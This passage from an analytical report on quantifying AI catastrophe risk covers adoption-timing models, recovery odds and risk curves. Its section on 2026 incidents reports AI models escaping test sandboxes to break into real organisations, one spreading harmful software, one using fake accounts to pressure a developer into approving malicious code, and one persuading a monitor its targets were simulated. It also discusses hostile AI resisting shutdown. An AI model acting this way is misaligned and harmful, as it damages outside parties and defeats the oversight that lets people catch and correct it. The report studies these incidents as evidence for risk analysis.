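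People become more confident that a disaster won't happen the longer they go without one. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to occur. By this report's calculation, μ falls to 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3% after 40.

A planner who wants the highest expected output, net of damage, should let a sector adopt once

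αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

where α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two technologies. The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μλ is the hazard of a disaster, η is the chance of getting stuck, and the bracket is the cost of being stuck forever. That cost is the output the old technology would have produced, plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output.

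The hazard matters only in combination with η. If every sector could switch back immediately, the right side would be zero, and the planner should adopt any better technology at once, despite a 20% chance of disaster. The table shows this report's calculation of how much time should pass before every sector has adopted the technology, using the other numbers from the example. For a 50% chance of getting stuck, Acemoglu and Lensman report about 40 and almost 60 years.

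| Chance that a sector cannot switch back | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | At once | At once |
| 10% | 22 years | 34 years |
| 50% | 43 years | 59 years |

A model with a single catastrophe probability would have the same 20% in every row.

A more productive technology can take longer to spread because a sector that gets stuck suffers damage that grows along with the technology. At the example's discount rate of 4%, the discounted total of endless damage is 71 times the first year's damage if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. The least dangerous sectors should still adopt the faster-growing technology earlier, after 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones should wait longer. Whether faster growth calls for more caution or less depends on how severe the damage is. If the damage is smaller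 than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

The exact waits deserve little weight. The factor of 500 arises because growth is only just below the discount rate. The model breaks down if growth is any higher, so it can't represent the growth of 10% or 30% a year considered by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner.

Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In one of the paper's illustrations, firms in the most dangerous sector bear a little less than half of it. By this report's calculation, every sector then adopts within about 31 years instead of 43 at the lower growth rate. A uniform tax would slow adoption in every sector, but it couldn't change the order in which sectors adopt, and the sectors most dangerous for society may be the most profitable for firms. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring the most dangerous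 sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen.

### Learning by waiting or by using

People in this model learn by waiting. How soon the disaster comes to light does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that if people discover harms only by using AI in the real world, faster adoption reveals the harms sooner, and they learn nothing by waiting. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

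This is a good argument for trying out AI where mistakes are mild and reversible, but a poor one where a trial could cause permanent loss. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that society might experiment by adopting the technology in a few sectors first. They leave the analysis of this to future work.

### What a trial is worth

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models learning by use. A firm has an AI product that is unsafe with probability λ and can be on the market in two periods. If the firm deploys it in the first period, everyone finds out whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it before the second.

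Suppose, using this report's own figures, that a safe product earns the firm 100 per period, an unsafe one costs it 100 in liability, and the probability λ that the product is unsafe is 60%. Deploying for one period loses 20 on average, and committing to two periods loses 40. But a firm that can withdraw an unsafe product after the first period expects to gain 20, because it has a 40% chance of earning 200 and a 60% chance of losing 100. The value of the information is the difference of 60 between committing and being able to withdraw, since the firm has a 60% chance of avoiding a second loss of 100.

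If the firm couldn't withdraw the product, the same information would be worthless. A one-disaster model ends with the first failure, so it leaves out the value this information has when the firm can withdraw. The model's 60% chance of failure would be correct, but a firm that relied on the model would wrongly decide against the trial.

The firm can also wait and spend the first period testing. Tests never fail a safe product, but they catch an unsafe one only with probability β. In this example, waiting is better than deploying if the tests catch more than two-thirds of unsafe products. Good testing therefore reduces the value of learning from accidents.

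### Deploying too early and holding back

With two firms, each can also learn from the other. In Choi and colleagues' model, the two products' risks may be unrelated, identical or anything in between. If they are identical, one firm's failure proves that the other's product is unsafe too. Choi and colleagues also assume that firms on the market together share its profits and liabilities equally, except that a firm that deploys a safe product before its rival keeps a larger share in the second period.

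The table applies the paper's formulas to figures chosen for this report. A lone firm again earns 100 per period from a safe product and loses 100 from an unsafe one. In the first two columns, each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, tests are perfect, and an early firm keeps 90% of the market. In the last column, that chance is 60%, tests catch three-quarters of unsafe products, and an early firm keeps 60% of the market.

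| Expected profit of one firm | Identical products, perfect tests | Unrelated products, perfect tests | Identical products, weaker tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms deploy early | 17.5 | 29.9 | 10.0 |
| Both firms wait | 22.5 | 34.9 | 6.9 |
| It deploys early, its rival waits | 30.5 | 33.0 | 4.0 |
| It waits, its rival deploys early | 4.5 | 26.8 | 16.0 |

With identical products and perfect tests, the firms deploy too early. They learn nothing from early deployment that they couldn't learn from a test, and both would earn more if both waited. But each firm earns more by deploying, whether its rival waits (30.5 against 22.5) or deploys (17.5 against 4.5). Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

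If the products are unrelated, a firm that expects its rival to wait would rather wait too, so firms that trust each other to wait can now avoid the race. A race is still possible, because a firm that expects its rival to deploy will also deploy, out of what Choi and colleagues call fear of missing out.

Similarity matters because a head start is valuable only when both products are safe. If the rival's product is unsafe, a firm with a safe one gets the whole market in the second period anyway. The chance that both are safe is 45% when the products are identical and 20% when they are unrelated. If both are safe, a head start raises the early firm's second-period profit from 50 to 90, so it is worth 18 on average with identical products and 8 with unrelated ones. Deploying alone in the first period costs 10 on average, so it is worthwhile if the products are identical but not if they are unrelated.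 With these figures, a correlation of about 0.2 between the products' risks is enough to make early deployment the better choice whatever the rival does.

The last column shows the opposite distortion. The firms would earn more if both deployed early, because they would learn for certain whether the technology was safe. But a firm that waits can let its rival take the risk and then deploy only if nothing goes wrong, which earns it 16 instead of 10. Both firms therefore wait, and neither learns anything from the other.

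Holding back is a distortion only when judged by the firms' joint profits, which exclude any harm beyond the firms' liability. By this report's calculation, waiting in the last column is better for society once an unsafe product does more than about 1.2 times as much harm in a period as a safe one does good. Choi and colleagues likewise conclude that, for catastrophes in general, nobody should deploy early if the damage is large enough and the two periods count about equally. The information value of a failure is therefore a reason to run trials whose failures would be mild, but not to risk a large accident.

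### Many systems failing alike

Similar technology is also dangerous for a reason unrelated to competition, which is that similar systems can fail together. In an example invented for this report, ten hospitals each use an AI system with a 10% chance of failing. If the systems fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 65%, and the chance that they all fail is one in ten billion. If they are copies of the same model and always fail together, both chances are 10%. The expected number of failures is one in either case.

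When one of several unrelated systems fails, the other hospitals can take over the affected patients, but when all the copies fail, no hospital can help the rest. Someone who looked only at the chance of any failure would miss this difference and prefer the copies. A modeller could account for it with a single catastrophe probability by defining the disaster as the failure of all ten, but that probability would leave out the smaller failures.

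Choi and colleagues warn that banks and hospitals may come to depend on a few AI models, so that one flaw disrupts them all at once. But their equations don't count simultaneous failure as an extra harm. Damage is proportional to market share, so if both firms deploy early, the expected damage is the same whether their products are identical or unrelated. The model explains why similar firms race, but it understates the harm that similarity could do to everyone else.

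Similarity does have one advantage, which is that a failure in one system is a warning about the others.

### The test incidents of 2026

Both models assume that people notice a failure immediately and understand what it means. This assumption can be compared with several real failures in 2026 that were small enough to survive.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations during exercises that asked them to break into fictional ones. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake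 in the set-up had left a connection open. In one case, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. By the time it published the report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

One company's failure prompted another to look for its own failures, which fits the idea that companies learn from rivals. The warning was useful even though the causes differed. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out.

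The discovery was much slower than the models assume. Until July, the absence of reports had looked like evidence of safety. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and was found only in August. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Unnoticed disasters matter for Acemoglu and Lensman's planner, who becomes more confident with every year without a reported disaster. If people noticed only half of all disasters, 20 years without a report should lower μ from 20% to 15% rather than to 8%, by this report's calculation. Adoption should then be slower, and better monitoring would be valuable even if it prevented no failures directly.

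Understanding the incidents also took time. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was part of a simulation. By 9 September, after closer study, it had concluded that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. The main remedy under the first diagnosis was better isolation of tests, while the second also required changes in training. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, so in Choi and colleagues' terms, β was low for this flaw.

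### What changed, and what the incidents can show

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company responded by pausing cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and the riskier parts of their training. It moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and added monitors that stop a test when a model tries to leave its environment. It also asked outside testers to check the isolation before each test and to tell the model which targets are off limits.

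Most of the paused work had resumed by the end of August. The pause is therefore weak evidence against Tan's claim that small disasters don't slow a race, although it shows that such disasters can change how a company runs its tests.

Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). Outside investigation is valuable because most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents.

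It is harder to say whether the models themselves have improved. When Anthropic recreated the most serious incident as a simulation, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

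In a separate incident, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because the models detected that they were being tested. If they did detect it, their good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

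Cases like these are good evidence that a particular weakness exists and a particular safeguard is missing, but poor evidence of how likely a larger failure is. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate does not apply to ordinary use, because the models' task was to attack something and they were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models.

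A larger failure might also have different causes. In all four incidents, a single model pursued its assigned task and did not try to hide what it was doing. People learned little from them about how to stop systems that conceal their actions or work together. Even without concealment, one of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the targets were simulated.

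The damage was also unusually easy to contain. The harmful software was online for about an hour before the repository's security systems removed it, and the rest of the world's computers kept working. A global catastrophe might destroy much of what people would need for repairs, so the chance of recovering from one has to be estimated separately.

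## From catastrophe to permanent loss: counting recovery separately

Researchers separate the chance of recovery from the chance of disaster by dividing the path to the worst outcome into stages and asking what could stop a disaster at each. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a disaster from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild.

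### Three layers of defence

A disaster causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers, so the probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a disaster starts, g is the chance that it becomes global once it has started, and e is the chance that it kills everyone once it is global. Since g and e are conditional on the earlier stages, the multiplication is valid even if the stages have causes in common. In these terms, the safety level in the 2013 race model lowers c, while g and e are fixed at 100%.

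In an example made up for this report, c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%. Each of the last three rows of the table halves one factor.

| | Disaster of any size | Global catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| Better prevention (c halved) | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Better response (g halved) | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Better resilience (e halved) | 20% | 10% | 0.5% |

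A model that counts only extinction would rate these policies equally, but they have different effects on disasters short of extinction. Suppose a contained disaster kills 0.1% of the world's 8.2 billion people and a global catastrophe with survivors kills 20%. By this report's calculation, expected deaths are about 230 million with no extra safety, about 115 million with either better prevention or better response, and 198 million with better resilience. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would see much less difference between the policies, because extinction would account for nearly all of the expected loss.

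To reduce the risk of extinction, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which factor people can most easily halve. The same cut in percentage points can reduce the risk more for one factor than for another. In the example, lowering c by five points reduces the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.75%, while lowering e by five points reduces it to 0.5%. Sometimes one layer has almost no chance of working. For example, a large asteroid that hit the Earth would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies than on containing the damage. If every layer has a decent chance of working, a large budget should cover all three, because the first improvements to each are usually the cheapest, though a small budget may do more good in a single layer.

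Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that they ignore interactions between the layers. For example, travel restrictions may slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment. They also consider only extinction, not other kinds of permanent loss.

### Permanent loss without a catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis published in October, include three kinds of permanent loss. One is extinction. Another is irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild an adequate civilisation. The last is permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way of regaining it. The total probability is

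P(permanent loss) = p_cat × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

where p_cat is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three kinds of permanent loss if that catastrophe happens. With p_cat at 10% and Q at 90%, the first term is 1%.

The second term covers losses that the three-layer formula leaves out. People might hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a good reason, until they no longer had the skills or institutions to take the decisions back. This could happen without anything breaking down. If the chance of it were 3%, the total in the example would be 4%. Food reserves and emergency shelters that halved the chance of permanent loss after a catastrophe would lower the total only to 3.5% (this report's calculation), because they would do nothing to prevent this gradual loss of control.

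Estimating Q takes care because the three kinds of loss can overlap. Suppose that after a catastrophe humanity has a 95% chance of avoiding extinction, a 93% chance of keeping or rebuilding an adequate civilisation, and a 92% chance of keeping or regaining control of its future. Multiplying these figures gives 81%, which is correct only if the three are independent. By this report's calculation, Q could be as high as 92% if the same few disasters cause all three losses, or as low as 80% if the losses never coincide. Some overlap is inevitable, since extinction would also end civilisation and human control.

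Sienicki and Sienicki also outline scores for four routes to catastrophe: AI systems with the wrong goals, human misuse, failures within organisations, and competitive pressure. A score combines factors such as how capable a system is, what it has access to and how weak the safeguards are. They warn against reading the scores as probabilities, which is an easy mistake because both run from 0 to 1. In their illustrative formula, a score of 0.5 means only that the weighted factors add up to zero, and whether they do depends on the scales and weights the modeller has chosen. Nobody has compared such scores with real outcomes.

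The equation for permanent loss is true by definition, so it doesn't measure how large the risk is, but it does show which estimates are missing. Someone who gives a p(doom) of 10% has to explain how much of it comes from catastrophes, how often humanity would recover from them, and how much involves no catastrophe.

### Damage that builds up

A third possibility, between a sudden disaster and a quiet loss of control, is that many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have withstood causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this "accumulative" risk and contrasts it with "decisive" risk, in which one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, ends humanity's prospects.

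Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made reasoned public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and governments struggling with their own crises fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

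No single disaster explains the loss in this scenario, but a trigger still starts the collapse, so the scenario belongs in the first term of Sienicki and Sienicki's equation. The gradual damage matters because it raises g and e. In an example made up for this report, the chance of a major cyberattack is always 20%. In a healthy society, the attack has a 10% chance of becoming a global catastrophe, which has a 1% chance of causing extinction, so the overall chance of extinction is 0.02%. If years of smaller harms raise those two figures to 50% and 10%, the overall chance is 1%, or fifty times as high. An analyst would miss this increase by looking only at the likelihood of an attack, which stays the same, or by examining each smaller harm separately, since none could end humanity by itself.

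Critics might object that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a local disaster can become global, so it supports a higher g. It is much weaker evidence about e, because the world economy recovered. A better reason to doubt recovery is that a worldwide collapse would leave no unaffected region to send help.

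### When a loss counts as permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a certain date is different from never recovering. If survivors of a collapse have a 1% chance of rebuilding each year, then in 37% of such collapses they will not have rebuilt after a century. An analyst who stopped counting then would call those collapses permanent, even though the survivors would eventually rebuild in every case if they faced no other danger.

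In reality they would face other dangers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a collapse that leaves humanity too weak to survive some later disaster, one that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided. If survivors rebuild at a rate r and the hazard of a fatal second disaster is h, the chance that the second disaster comes first is

h/(h + r).

If survivors recover at a constant rate r and face a constant extinction rate h, the chance that they die out before recovering is h/(r + h). With r at 1% a year and h at 0.1%, that chance is 9%. If rebuilding is ten times slower, it is 50%. The formula and figures are this report's own. Preserving seeds, tools and technical knowledge could therefore prevent extinction by speeding up rebuilding, even if survivors would eventually have rebuilt without them.

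A loss that is probably but not certainly permanent is also hard to classify. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a global dictatorship that has only a 1% chance of ever being overthrown. Many researchers define an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential. If "potential" means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship doesn't count, because an excellent future remains possible. Greaves considers this the wrong answer and prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. Under that definition, the dictatorship counts from the day it takes power, even if people eventually overthrow it.

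For Sienicki and Sienicki, the loss is permanent only if people never regain control. Their approach and Greaves's can give very different numbers for the same forecast. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global dictatorship, which people would have a 30% chance of overthrowing. Suppose also that the future is worth nothing if the dictatorship lasts and keeps its full value if it falls. By this report's calculation, the chance of permanent loss in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense is 7%. The dictatorship would destroy 70% of the future's expected value, so whether it is an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition depends on what counts as a large fraction of that value. Greaves suggests 90% but considers 50% reasonable too. The chance of existential catastrophe is zero with the 90% threshold and 10% with the 50% threshold.

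Greaves adds the condition of permanence to exclude catastrophes from which humanity recovers. In one such case, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, but they leave no descendants, and life returns to normal after 2200. This could be as bad as extinction. A description of risk that recorded only whether humanity recovers would group it with far milder disasters, so severity needs a separate estimate.

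People might also be mistaken about whether they can recover. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship has secretly used AI to make its rule permanent, while a resistance movement still reasonably hopes to win. Nobody outside the regime's inner circle can tell that the catastrophe has already happened.

### When the cause of the disaster persists

The case for expecting recovery from most catastrophes is fairly strong. RAND researchers wrote in Scientific American that some people would probably survive even a nuclear war started by an AI. They considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but calculated that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. RAND's 2025 report, quoted by The Sociable, examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering. It concluded that none of them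 would plausibly cause extinction unless someone was deliberately trying to, and that even then they would have to overcome significant constraints.

These findings are about the survival of the species. They are weaker evidence about the survival of civilisation, since a few hundred thousand scattered survivors might never rebuild it. They also include an exception for actors that seek extinction, and a hostile AI system could be one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for the danger that a deliberate actor tries to reach everyone, and one of their examples is an AI agent that kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. Unlike an asteroid, such an actor can anticipate people's plans for survival.

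Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes a similar distinction when planning for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. Some incidents are accidental, as when automated systems interact too fast for people to intervene, and these end once people disconnect the systems from each other. A hostile system, however, adapts to what people do, may survive their first attempts to stop it, and could return when they relax their precautions. Precautions such as a widespread shutdown of power or communications could also deprive billions of people of food, water and medical care. Survivors might have to choose between rebuilding and keeping the system contained.

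This could greatly reduce the odds of recovery. In the earlier example, survivors had a 1% chance of recovering each year and a 0.1% chance of dying out, which gave them a 9% chance of dying out before they recovered. If a hostile system added 1 percentage point to the annual chance of dying out and halved the annual chance of recovery, that 9% would rise to 69%, by this report's calculation. Estimates based on past wars and epidemics leave out both effects, because in those cases the fighting stopped or the disease receded.

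But many AI disasters would end too. If someone used AI to start an epidemic, the AI might play no part in what followed, and doctors could treat the disease like any other. If a fault in several AI systems brought down an electricity grid, engineers could disconnect them and restart the grid by other means. Past epidemics and blackouts are still a reasonable guide to disasters like these. The 2026 test incidents also ended without lasting damage, although those models were not trying to hide or resist being stopped.

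Even so, removing the cause doesn't always undo the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki note that by the time someone switches off an AI system, other people and systems may already have acted on its output, and essential services may depend on it. Gruetzemacher's accidental category also includes societies that have relied on AI for so long that they have lost the skills to manage without it, and nobody could restore those skills quickly. Human attackers may also persist, as a hostile AI might.

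How long a hostile AI could persist is also uncertain. Gruetzemacher points out that AI systems need data centres, networks and electricity, and would also need factories and robots to operate worldwide. A catastrophe that destroyed these would weaken the AI as well as its victims. Growiec and Prettner's argument that people could never regain control therefore applies best to a system that can already maintain its own infrastructure.

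Gruetzemacher argues that preparation could let people regain control, though with heavy losses, in some situations where they otherwise never could. For instance, secure authorisation for autonomous machines and physical shutdown controls for power plants would leave a hostile system with fewer ways to keep people from intervening. Nobody has tested this against the kind of system he has in mind, but the argument depends on people using physical and mathematical limits that a superintelligence can't get around, rather than on outwitting it.

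Greater resilience might also improve the response, an effect that the three-layer formula leaves out. Governments would be more willing to shut down infrastructure in an emergency if they knew that people had enough food, medicine and backup power to survive the shutdown. In the first example, halving e lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.5%. If the same preparations also led governments to act sooner, lowering g from 50% to 40%, the chance of extinction would fall to 0.4% and the chance of a global catastrophe would fall from 10% to 8% (this report's calculation).

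Since the chance of recovery depends so much on the cause, it makes sense to estimate it separately for each kind of disaster. The figures in the next table are invented for this report and assume that at most one of the disasters happens.

| Cause | Chance of global catastrophe | Chance that the loss is then permanent | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure failure | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
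| Misuse | 3% | 5% | 0.15% |
| Hostile AI | 2% | 40% | 0.80% |
| All causes | 10% | 10% | 1.00% |

Hostile AI causes a fifth of the catastrophes but four-fifths of the permanent losses. If an analyst assumed that people would recover from hostile AI as often as from misuse, they would estimate the total chance of permanent loss at 0.3% instead of 1%.

The best policy depends on whether people care more about the chance of a global catastrophe or the chance of permanent loss. Halving the chances of infrastructure failure and misuse would lower the chance of a global catastrophe from 10% to 6%, but the chance of permanent loss only from 1% to 0.9%. Halving the chance of a catastrophe caused by hostile AI would lower the chance of a global catastrophe only to 9%, but the chance of permanent loss to 0.6%.

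Sienicki and Sienicki warn that judging such policies by the recovery rate can mislead. After the first policy, 15% of the remaining catastrophes would lead to permanent loss, compared with 10% before. The share would rise because the policy had prevented many of the catastrophes people were most likely to recover from, not because recovery had become harder.

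## Scenarios and loss curves in place of one probability

To estimate recovery separately for each cause, an analyst has to list the causes, with a probability and an outcome for each. Nuclear engineers have worked from lists like this since the 1970s. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) turned the practice into a definition of risk as the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. The answers for each scenario form a triplet (s, p, x) of description, probability and damage, and the risk is the complete list of triplets.

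Engineers often define risk more simply, as probability multiplied by consequences. Kaplan and Garrick reject this definition because it equates a rare, enormous disaster with a frequent, small one.

### From a list to a curve

In an example made up for this report, AI could cause three kinds of disaster in the next ten years, and at most one of them will happen.

| Scenario | Probability | Deaths | Chance of at least this many deaths | Expected deaths |
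|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial accident | 10% | 1,000 | 11.01% | 100 |
| Coup carried out with AI | 1% | 1 million | 1.01% | 10,000 |
| Takeover that kills everyone | 0.01% | 8 billion | 0.01% | 800,000 |

To build the exceedance curve, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up the probabilities from the bottom of the table. This gives the fourth column, which forms a descending staircase when plotted against deaths. Kaplan and Garrick then draw a smooth curve through the steps, because each scenario stands for a range of similar ones: an "industrial accident" might kill 300 people or 3,000.

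The takeover accounts for less than a thousandth of the chance that something goes wrong, but for almost 99% of expected deaths.

Suppose a government can afford only one of three programmes. The first halves the chance of an accident, the second prevents nine out of ten coups, and the third prevents one out of a hundred takeovers.

| Programme | Chance of any disaster | Expected deaths | Chance of extinction |
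|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.01% | 810,100 | 0.0100% |
| Accident prevention | 6.01% | 810,050 | 0.0100% |
| Coup prevention | 10.11% | 801,100 | 0.0100% |
| Takeover prevention | 11.01% | 802,100 | 0.0099% |

Each programme is best by a different measure. Accident prevention reduces the number of disasters the most, coup prevention saves the most expected lives, and only takeover prevention lowers the chance of extinction. A single catastrophe probability requires a definition of catastrophe, and that definition could determine which programme is chosen before anyone has discussed the choice.

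Deaths are also only one kind of damage. A takeover that left everyone alive but powerless would not appear on this curve. Kaplan and Garrick allow for several kinds of damage, which turns the curve into a surface, but someone still has to decide which kinds to include.

A decision-maker can convert the curve into one number by assigning a utility to each size of loss, as in the equivalent-probability defence of p(doom). Kaplan and Garrick accept this but warn that it discards a great deal of information. I think the strongest reason to publish the curve is that people with different values can each convert it using their own utilities. They can't do this if they receive only a number based on someone else's utilities.

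### How sure anyone is of the curve

The choice between the second and third programmes is very sensitive to the chance of a takeover, which nobody can check. If that chance were 0.012% instead of 0.01%, takeover prevention would save 9,600 expected lives, more than the 9,000 that coup prevention saves.

Kaplan and Garrick deal with this by distinguishing frequency from probability. A frequency is how often something would happen if people repeated the same course of action many times. A probability is a degree of belief, which can be about a frequency. The analyst draws a family of curves instead of one and labels each with a level of confidence. The 90% curve means the analyst is 90% confident that losses of a given size or more would occur no more often than the curve shows.

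Suppose two analysts both put the chance of a takeover at 0.01%. One is sure of the figure. The other thinks there is a 90% chance that the true frequency is 0.001% and a 10% chance that it is 0.091%, which also averages 0.01%. If a safeguard is worth its price only when the frequency is above 0.05%, neither analyst would buy it today. But the second should be willing to pay for research, because there is one chance in ten that the research would change the decision. (The figures are this report's own.)

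Critics of early reactor studies also objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding a category called "other" and estimating its frequency as they would for any listed scenario. The main evidence for that estimate is that no scenario in the category has happened yet, since any that had would be on the list.

This is a fair answer for a mature industry but a weaker one for AI. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that unlisted disasters happen once in ten years or once in a thousand. By this report's calculation, twenty years without one would reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 11%, but four years would reduce it only to 40%. The calculation also assumes that the technology stays the same, and years without a disaster from weak systems are poor evidence about powerful ones.

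Kaplan and Garrick also argue that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same curves. But AI researchers who have read the same papers disagree widely, and when data are scarce, estimates depend heavily on what each researcher believed beforehand.

The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven argues that analysts should also report the strength of the knowledge behind a probability. They should state whether the assumptions are reasonable, how much reliable data exists, whether experts agree, and how well anyone understands the processes involved. A family of curves doesn't provide this information, because it represents doubts about one set of probabilities with more probabilities, which may depend on the same assumptions. In the example, the 10% for an accident could come from long experience with industrial safety and the 0.01% for a takeover only from arguments, but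 the two figures look equally well supported in a table.

Aven's proposal is hard to apply because no formula combines a probability with a grade for the knowledge behind it. One official who read "0.01%, weak knowledge" might reasonably conclude that the danger is speculative, and another that it could be much larger. They would at least know that they disagreed about what the weak knowledge implies.

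### Scoring an AI system

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often chains of failures lead to disaster. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) extends the method to general-purpose AI. Engineers can usually combine known failure rates for pumps and valves, but an AI system has no such parts and may fail in ways its designers never considered.

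The assessors therefore start from a checklist of what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. For each item, they write scenarios that trace a path from the system to a harm, and estimate each step. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence of how likely a criminal is to do the same. The assessors then place each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten. A lookup table turns each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

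This report applied the tables to its three-event example. Each probability falls on the boundary between two bands, and the calculation uses the higher band.

| Scenario | Severity band | Likelihood band | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial accident | Severe (700 deaths or more) | At least 1 in 10 | 7 |
| Coup carried out with AI | Devastating (40,000 or more) | At least 1 in 100 | 7 |
| Takeover that kills everyone | Globally catastrophic (500 million or more) | At least 1 in 10,000 | 8 |

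The accident and the coup get the same score, although the coup causes a hundred times as many expected deaths. Broad bands also hide progress. If better safeguards cut the chance of a takeover from 0.09% to 0.01%, the score would still be 8, but a further cut to 0.009% would lower it to 7.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would suggest a precision that nobody has. They also argue that reducing a whole assessment to one number hides how different risks would affect society. Their report card still gives an overall figure, the highest level that any scenario reaches, so a system with ten separate routes to extinction could score the same as a system with one. The difference appears only in the accompanying table, which counts the scenarios in each combination of bands.

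Taking the highest level stops many minor risks from diluting a serious one in an average, but it also makes the headline score a poor guide to total danger. I would use this method to find scenarios that developers have overlooked, and be much more careful about using the scores to decide which of two systems is safer.

### Modelling misuse step by step

The research organisation SaferAI has tried to quantify AI risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

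For each kind of attack, the expected annual loss is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In an example invented for this report, 100 groups make ten attempts each, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected loss is $50 million. If AI raises each factor by only half, the expected loss grows about fivefold, to about $253 million, because the increases multiply.

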